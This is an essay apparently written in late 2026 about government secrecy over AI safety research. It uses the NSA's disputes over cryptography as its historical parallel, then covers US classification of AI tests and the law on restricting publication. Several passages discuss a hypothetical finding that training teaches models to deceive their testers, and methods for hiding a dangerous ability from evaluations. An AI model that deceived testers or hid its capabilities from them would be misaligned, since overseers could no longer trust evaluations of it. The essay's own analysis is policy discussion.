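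The NSA had therefore helped to make DES stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and outsiders correctly judged only the change they could test. Anyone could estimate the cost of a machine that tried every key. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist thought that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. Schneier recounts in *The Legacy of DES* that a $220,000 machine did it in a few days in 1998. Outsiders needed either IBM's reasons or fourteen years of research to judge the S-boxes.

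The experts who worked in secret also had gaps in their knowledge. The NSA had helped the IBM team with DES, but in the early 1990s an outsider, Mitsuru Matsui of Japan, discovered an attack that the design had not fully allowed for. His method, linear cryptanalysis, needs less text than the differential attack and works with any messages rather than specially chosen ones. Coppersmith admitted that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to it and that, as far as he could remember, the team had not used that rule. The attack was still too demanding to threaten DES in practice.

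Matsui could study DES because the bureau had published it. Schneier writes that the first academic cryptographers learned their trade by trying to break DES or to understand what the NSA had changed in it. When NIST sought a replacement in 1997, it held an open competition. Entrants had to explain their designs, and they attacked each other's designs.

### The NSA and the universities

Public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA more than DES did. Johnson wrote that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' society that published Hellman's papers, warning that its authors might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. Johnson's account agrees, but adds that Meyer had been pressing the same idea inside the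 agency.

Hellman was due to present new work with two students at Cornell University that October. He had earlier asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman had a permanent post and a better claim to the university's protection, so he gave the students' talks while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

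In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reasons and no end date, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, officials lifted both orders within months.

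Inman first had his lawyers draft a bill for a board that could block the spread of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. The bill had no chance in Congress. The agency also sought influence over research grants. It had let through the grant that paid for Rivest's part in RSA because his proposal was too general for reviewers to see where it led. In 1980 it objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his results. The National Science Foundation funded both men, though Adleman had to accept a review of up to 60 days for any result that might need classification.

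Inman had more success when he talked to the academics. At Berkeley he argued with a hostile faculty for an hour, until a senior administrator asked what they would do if Inman were telling the truth. In 1980 a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer began to design a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because none of the academics had sought a clearance and they could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It proposed instead that authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. Hellman voted for the plan, but Davida dissented because he feared it would lead to compulsory review.

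By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under a voluntary arrangement. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors, but still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no lasting harm to academic research and described the arrangement as still in effect. Inman remembered that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied. Both accounts may be right, since people can stop using a voluntary system without formally ending it.

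Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage to intelligence had been smaller than he feared, because few foreign users adopted strong ciphers quickly. He said that after thefts such as that of designs for the F-35 fighter, he would now ask how soon the academics could make their systems available to protect companies. Hellman also had regrets, because he thought he had listened to his ego in the dispute and had not tried hard enough to work out what was right.

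### How far AI resembles a cipher

Academics could correct mistakes made in classified work because a cipher is a short set of instructions, and anyone who has the instructions and a computer can test it. Some AI safety research is similar. If the deception in the hypothetical laboratory's models also appeared in small models, a university group could probably discover it independently, much as Diffie and Hellman rediscovered Ellis's idea. A fault that appears only in the largest models is harder to rediscover, and interpretability researchers would need the weights to explain it.

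A closer parallel is Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA supplied in 1993 for a telephone chip with built-in access for the police. In 1994, Matt Blaze of Bell Laboratories tested a device that used the cipher and showed that users could defeat the police access. He could examine the device's behaviour but not the cipher itself, which cryptographers could study properly only after the NSA declassified it in 1998. Researchers who can query an AI model but not inspect its internals are in much the same position as Blaze was.

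The voluntary review is also hard to copy. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. Dangerous papers were rare. AI research has far more authors, and much of the expertise a reviewing agency would need is at the companies whose work it would review.

The NSA also gained when foreign ciphers stayed weak. A government that kept an AI safety technique secret would gain much less from its rivals' ignorance, because an unsafe model can harm people outside the country that built it.

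## How far has state secrecy reached frontier AI?

By December 2026 the American government had classified its methods for testing AI models' hacking ability, and its civilian testing centre had stopped publishing results. The government had not classified the research of the companies that build the models, but the NSA had reportedly asked two of them to pause their work on cryptography, a subject the agency had tried to keep out of universities in the 1970s.

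### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up, among other things, "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department, which runs the government's main AI testing centre, is not on that list.

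The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company may ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The company may help choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their own defences. Under Trump's text, the 30 days come before this first, limited release, though press accounts often describe them as coming before release in general.

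Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, permits or preclearance for developing or publishing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

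A model meets the criteria only through its cyber capabilities, so one that deceived its testers but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The invented laboratory's finding about deceptive training would stay outside the classified process unless NSA testers happened to notice the same behaviour in a model they were examining for other reasons.

Outsiders may still learn what the testers find. Trump told officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the benchmarks as something industry may use to assess its own models. Neither text defines "researcher" or states whether officials will prepare unclassified versions. Without them, the ordinary rules on clearances and need-to-know would apply.

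The government has also shown that it can act without a company's consent. The Congressional Research Service noted that by early July the government had required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the measure as export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed and then approved a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A company would have to consider these powers when deciding whether to volunteer for a review.

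### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. Officials also would not reveal who had seen the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

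*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A company that knows how officials will judge its model can prepare for the review, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors that have never read the rules.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers had already attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even reveal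 that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

By early September federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal does not show that the framework is classified, because the act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and confidential business information as well as properly classified records.

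A columnist in Semafor defended the administration, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Private companies know much more about AI safety than officials do, the columnist argued, so the reviews mainly give the government a head start on what is coming. The columnist added that any government would keep private what it learns about cyber attack and defence, but conceded that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or cars that way.

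This is a good reason to keep test questions secret. A developer who had them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA. It is a weaker reason to hide the procedure, because publishing the length of a review, the rules for handling a company's model and how officials choose trusted partners would reveal little about hacking. If the columnist was right that there is little to hide, publication would do little harm.

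### CAISSI stops publishing

The government's civilian testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When the department named it CAISI in June 2025, its tasks included leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. This made it the part of the government most likely to produce test results that a university researcher could read.

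Within about a week of the June order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models for the government.

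The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but publication had not resumed three months after the framework was finished. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

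Nobody has explained the silence publicly. Members of Congress asked about it in August, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions in November. Possible reasons include national security and a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials told the Hindustan Times that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

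The government had withheld AI safety results before, without claiming they were secret. In October 2024 researchers at a conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also found weaknesses in the government's testing guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre, finished a report on the exercise near the end of President Biden's term. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reported that the institute withheld it because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. Companies could have used the results, but they had no more access to them than if the report had been classified.

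British practice suggests that government testers can handle sensitive models without keeping all their findings secret. Transformer found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents describing tests of their models list several vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's AI Security Institute and none by CAISI. Secrecy may not be the only cause of this difference, because the British institute has over three times as many staff and a budget about six times CAISI's by Transformer's estimate, or eight times by the Associated Press's.

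### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that coordinates AI policy. Intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

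The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the start of a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and began planning a system for companies to report incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

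Officials have described a light-touch approach and expect industry to remain the main manager of AI risks, although the Force could continue past its deadline or hand its functions to an agency, according to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. On 3 December its members met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September and agreed on dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

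Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of leaders presents model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. Nothing the Force has announced restricts publication, and putting an intelligence chief in charge of a subject does not by itself make it classified. The concern is more that intelligence officials may withhold information out of habit, because they have long worked under a system that the 9/11 Commission criticized for penalizing them when they share information but not when they withhold it.

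### A request to pause cryptography research

The newest development came on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not think the discoveries posed an immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

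Officials did not describe the discoveries or name the companies. Eight large technology firms, including the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, endorsed the advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that he had been briefed on something important but wrote, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet," according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

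The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report. OpenAI had reportedly sealed off its cryptography research internally before the request. Cornelißen (2026) added in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* that the NSA had itself spent months using AI to examine encryption standards and was keeping the results secret.

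If the reports are accurate, the NSA asked for compartmentation without classifying anything. The request had no legal force, so the companies could have refused. It went further than the voluntary review that Admiral Inman negotiated with academics around 1980, which applied to papers before publication and did not restrict the research itself.

In the same week, Anthropic published a different cryptographic result, an algorithm found with unreleased Claude models that had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in two standards for quantum-resistant encryption. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* reports that the company sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing. The cryptographers advised everyone to continue switching to the new standards, because the older systems were easier for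 a quantum computer to break. They also warned that others would probably improve the attack.

Outsiders learned of Anthropic's discovery and of others that companies had kept private within days of each other, but they could assess only Anthropic's. Experts could tell the public what Anthropic's paper meant, while the significance of the private discoveries remained unclear, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. This is not a fair test of openness, because Anthropic's result posed no practical threat and the companies may have kept the others private precisely because they were more dangerous.

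### Classified, undisclosed and open

| Information | Status in December 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The government's cyber tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified | The president, in the June order |
| The NSA's own AI-assisted study of encryption | Reportedly secret | The NSA |
| The voluntary testing framework | Undisclosed | The White House |
| CAISSI's assessments of models since June 2026 | Undisclosed | Administration officials |
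| The companies' discoveries about encryption in use | Undisclosed | The companies and the agencies they told |
| Companies' alignment and interpretability research | Open to publication | Each company |

Most company research falls in the last row, since the government doesn't stop companies from publishing it.

Undisclosed information is easier to release than classified information, because an official can just publish it. But an unpublished CAISSI assessment lacks the release date and the appeals panel that come with classification. An outsider can request the assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, as Protect Democracy did with the framework, but must first know or guess that it exists.

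### Proposals to go further

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at every cognitive task. It asked Congress for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and for the highest priority in defence supply. The commission did not ask for secrecy, but its plan would have made secrecy much easier, because officials can classify what a company produces for the government under contract.

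In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers in a secure location. He wanted security clearances for them, constant monitoring, and strict division of information among them. He thought that leading companies were failing to protect their algorithmic secrets (the methods that make training more efficient) as well as their model weights, and that China could easily steal those secrets.

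Other proposals would restrict less. Gladstone AI, a company the State Department had hired to study the risks, suggested in 2024 that the government consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described five levels of protection for weights that a company could adopt without classifying its research. They thought companies would need the government's help to reach the highest level, which is meant to resist the most capable foreign intelligence services.

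In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and forbid some kinds of AI research. They wanted to stop anyone from doing the work that Aschenbrenner wanted Americans to do in secret.

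Some people who take the security threat seriously also oppose a crash program. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm rivals and invite them to sabotage it. The government does not appear to have adopted any of these plans. Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in November 2025, but that program uses AI to speed up scientific research and does not put the companies' work under government control.

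### What the law allows

An official could not classify most of the alignment research that companies do, because the government must own or control information to classify it. Obama's classification order defines control narrowly, as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. When NSA staff test a company's model, they can classify their test results, but not the company's training methods or internal experiments, which they did not originate.

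Contracts are the simplest way around this limit. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government could also buy a company or its research, but a president who wanted to seize a company would probably need Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it.

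Obama's order also exempts some basic research, but National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 after years of dispute over Soviet access to American science, addresses university research more directly. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and classification is the proper way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. This protects universities from vague, informal restrictions, but not from a formal decision to classify. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed the directive in 2001 as national security adviser, and the Hindustan Times lists her among the outside participants in the Super Intelligence Force.

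The directive offers little protection to alignment research at companies, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and expressly excludes proprietary research. A university group studying deception in small models with a federal grant would have a good claim to protection, but a company that found the same behaviour and kept it as a trade secret would not.

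The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order private inventors to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful. George Davida received such an order in 1978. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 were in force in 2022. Inventors can claim compensation. The act applies only if someone seeks a patent, so a company can avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret.

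The "born secret" rule for Restricted Data could cover an AI model's answer if the model worked out an unpublished detail of nuclear bomb design. It would not cover a finding about why the model deceives people. Congress would have to pass a new law to create an equivalent category for AI.

Export controls can take effect faster, as Anthropic discovered. Under the Commerce Department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export. Those rules could keep weights or an unpublished method from many people who work on AI safety. But they exempt published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so they restrict a company more when it shares a finding privately than when it publishes it.

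### The hydrogen bomb article

Any law that forbade researchers to publish their own findings would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

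In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, the freelance journalist Howard Morland, had worked out the bomb's basic principle from public sources and interviews. The Energy Department claimed that the article contained Restricted Data, even though Morland had no clearance and had not stolen any documents. Warren thought the article did not amount to instructions for building a bomb but might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He also distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, because those were historical and because a statute allowed courts to block the release of nuclear secrets.

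The magazine appealed, but no higher court decided whether Warren was right. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached similar conclusions independently. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

Both sides can use the case. It shows that a judge may restrain private research that nobody has leaked, if a statute covers the subject and the possible harm is extreme. A recipe for evading every safety test might persuade another judge to do the same. A warning that a common training method teaches models to deceive would be much harder to restrain, since publishing it would help developers fix the fault. The case also shows that an order against one author does little when others can reach the same result. In a separate case, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects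 computer source code, but judges have not settled whether model weights, which are files of learned numbers, count as speech.

People can also sign away much of this protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the review his secrecy agreement required. He had to give up his profits, although the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed classified information. Researchers who joined a project like the one Aschenbrenner described would have to sign similar agreements. Courts also have nothing to review when a company agrees to pause its research at the NSA's request.

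## What is the case for keeping AI safety findings secret?

The American government has classified its own tests of AI models, and it could try to extend secrecy to companies' safety research. Supporters can point to the danger of theft, findings that help attackers or rivals as well as defenders, the value of a lead over other countries, and people's reluctance to report failures in public. These arguments are sound for some safety findings and much weaker for others.

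### Theft and the recorder at OpenAI

An algorithmic insight, such as why a new training method works, is easier to steal than a model's weights because a thief can remember it. It is also useful for longer because a rival can apply it to every later model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats protecting algorithmic secrets as a separate question from protecting weights in its list of unsolved research problems.

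Spies recruit or place people inside technology companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty Of Acting As An Agent*, a jury convicted a Twitter manager over a bribery scheme to pass users' information to Saudi Arabia. The department also charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing over 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for Chinese companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

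A case at OpenAI that autumn shows how a thief might collect insights without accessing the weights. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. Around 30 September, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, technical progress and dealings with the government.

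The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings there. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October on the only charge against him, intercepting oral communications (World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*). He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, and that he had uploaded some of them to Dropbox (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026)).

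As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly established that a government sponsored the recording. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes an October court filing in which prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest. But Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reported that the filing left open whether Alfozan wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

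Prosecutors later said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later they told the court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

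If the allegations are true, OpenAI's guards protected the weights while an employee recorded weeks of conversation. American officials generally can't bring personal electronics into rooms where they discuss the most sensitive secrets, so government rules might have prevented this. But a company can ban devices and search its meeting rooms even if its research isn't classified.

The danger of theft is also a poor reason to hide a finding that a company would otherwise publish. If the invented laboratory published its warning that a training method teaches models to deceive, nobody would need to steal it. If the government classified the warning and a spy stole it, the foreign developer would have it while American universities would not. Similarly, the Soviet Union learned about Venona several years before the CIA did.

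### Findings with two uses

Explaining how a model works can help someone build a stronger one. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to understand how language models learn from the text in front of them, and in 2022 they published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a part of a language model that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next.

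Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, by Fu, Dao and colleagues, turned this behaviour into a small test for a family of models that competed with the standard design, and those models did badly. The interpretability result helped the researchers redesign them to do what induction heads do, and the new version was more capable, coming close to the standard design at predicting ordinary text.

Preventing this by withholding the original paper would have been hard, because a reviewer would have had to foresee that particular use or hold back nearly all research that explains why models work well. The finding also gave other interpretability researchers a simple, well-understood mechanism to test their methods on. Secrecy makes more sense when a result comes with a large and obvious improvement, such as a cheaper way to train.

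Tests for dangerous knowledge pose a more direct risk, because the best questions and answers would also make a good study guide for someone building a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. To reduce the risk, Li and colleagues asked mainly about knowledge close to the dangerous material, and they removed sensitive questions before publishing the set.

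Anyone can now use the published questions to test a model, or to test a technique for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Because the questions cover topics close to weapons, a model's score is only indirect evidence of what it knows about weapons themselves. Testers who need direct evidence have a strong reason to keep their own questions secret, though they could still publish roughly how the model did.

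### Spending a lead on safety

A country whose developers are a year ahead could spend six months testing and repairing a model and still finish first. If leaks cut the lead to one month, its leaders would face much more pressure to skip the repairs. Aschenbrenner used this argument in *Situational Awareness* to support tight security around algorithmic secrets.

Secrecy may have lengthened a lead in nuclear research during the Second World War. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German work. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing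 on fission. He suspected that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a more pessimistic lesson from the atomic project, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. Soviet spies had obtained secrets even from Los Alamos, and Ord argued that an AI project with equally strict security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejected plans to leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leading project would have very little time to do it.

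Supporters of secrecy can answer that the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States, despite what its spies had sent. A four-year lead in AI would be enormous. But Soviet engineers spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors. A rival that already had enough chips could use a stolen training method much sooner. Ord's argument is therefore strongest when the rival is well equipped, and those are the rivals that most worry people who want to protect a lead.

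A country also has to use its lead well. Barnett and Scher examined a scenario in which the United States races to develop advanced AI and takes control of its global development. They thought the centralized project could impose safeguards and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but they still rated the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. They listed seven difficult things the project would have to do, only one of which was staying ahead. They preferred an internationally coordinated halt, so they were not neutral judges of the plan, but their list shows that a lead alone would leave many problems unsolved.

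Secrecy can make some of those other tasks harder. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to Hatz, they argued that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organizations and undermine the trust countries need to cooperate. They counted excessive secrecy among the reasons the plan lost support, along with Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics, so nobody can say how much secrecy contributed. The argument about deliberation still applies to a country with a secret lead, because its leaders would have fewer experts to ask how to use the extra time.

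Hiding safety findings would extend the lead only if those findings also helped rivals build stronger models. A warning about deception might even slow a rival down, since its developers would have to stop and investigate.

### Whether privacy makes people candid

People often report mistakes more freely when they do not expect punishment or publicity. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported it under a company scheme that promised not to punish them. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later a Trans World Airlines crew made much the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

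The privacy of United's scheme probably encouraged the crew to report, but it also kept the warning inside one company. In 1976 the American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to protect people who report mistakes while letting others learn from them. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot fine them. NASA removes details that would identify them and makes many of the reports public.

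It would be harder to hide who had reported a failure in frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models and readers might recognize a model from a description of its behaviour. Companies may also worry about lawsuits, share prices or rivals using the report in their advertising. These are good reasons to let companies report some incidents privately at first, and to delay publishing the details or make them less specific, but they do not require a government to classify what was learned from the incident.

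Secrecy also does little to relieve pressure from inside an organization. With war approaching, the Energy Department was reluctant to deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, even in the secret estimate of 2002. A laboratory employee who fears a manager's reaction more than press coverage would have similar reasons to stay quiet in a secret report.

### Who gains from disclosure

These arguments apply to different findings, so it is more useful to ask who would gain most if a particular finding became public: defenders, who repair models or protect their users; attackers, who want to misuse a model or break its safeguards; or rival developers, who want to build a better model.

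| Finding | Who gains most from disclosure | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that a common training method teaches deception | Defenders, including every developer who uses the method | Weak |
| A way to remove the fault | Defenders | Weak, unless it also makes models much more capable |
| A working recipe for hiding a dangerous ability from testers | Attackers | Strong |
| The questions in a direct test of weapons knowledge | Attackers, and developers who would train their models on the test | Strong |
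| An unrepaired flaw in a model that people are using | Attackers before the repair, defenders afterwards | Strong but temporary |
| An interpretability result that shows how to train stronger models | Rival developers | Moderate, depending on the size of the gain |
| An account of why a safety test failed | Defenders | Weak once the flaw is repaired |

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) proposed judging such cases by whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders had an effective remedy that they could spread quickly. Computer security researchers often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers should not simply copy this custom, because some harmful uses of AI have no easy fix. A flaw that nobody can repair may deserve longer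 secrecy, but developers also have more need to know about it before they release another model.

One discovery can contain findings from several rows. The invented laboratory could publish its warning and remedy but withhold the exact method for making a model deceive its testers. Some outsiders would then have trouble checking the claim, so the laboratory might have to give a few of them more detail in private.

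### Telling a rival

Some safety findings help attackers, but helping a rival country with safety can benefit everyone. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not start a war, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about it.

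This works better for some technologies than for others. Hatz summarizes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information about its own weapons. A general idea, like the one McNaughton described, is much easier to share.

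Sharing safety findings may also lead a rival to take more risks. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, also described by Hatz, investing in safety could sometimes increase the overall danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A government might therefore hesitate to share a technique that removed a rival's last reason for delay. A warning that the rival's training method teaches models to deceive is less likely to have this effect, because it gives the rival a new reason to wait. A laboratory could also explain the fault without handing over its weights or revealing how to build its best model.

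## What would outside researchers lose, and what would they stop contributing?

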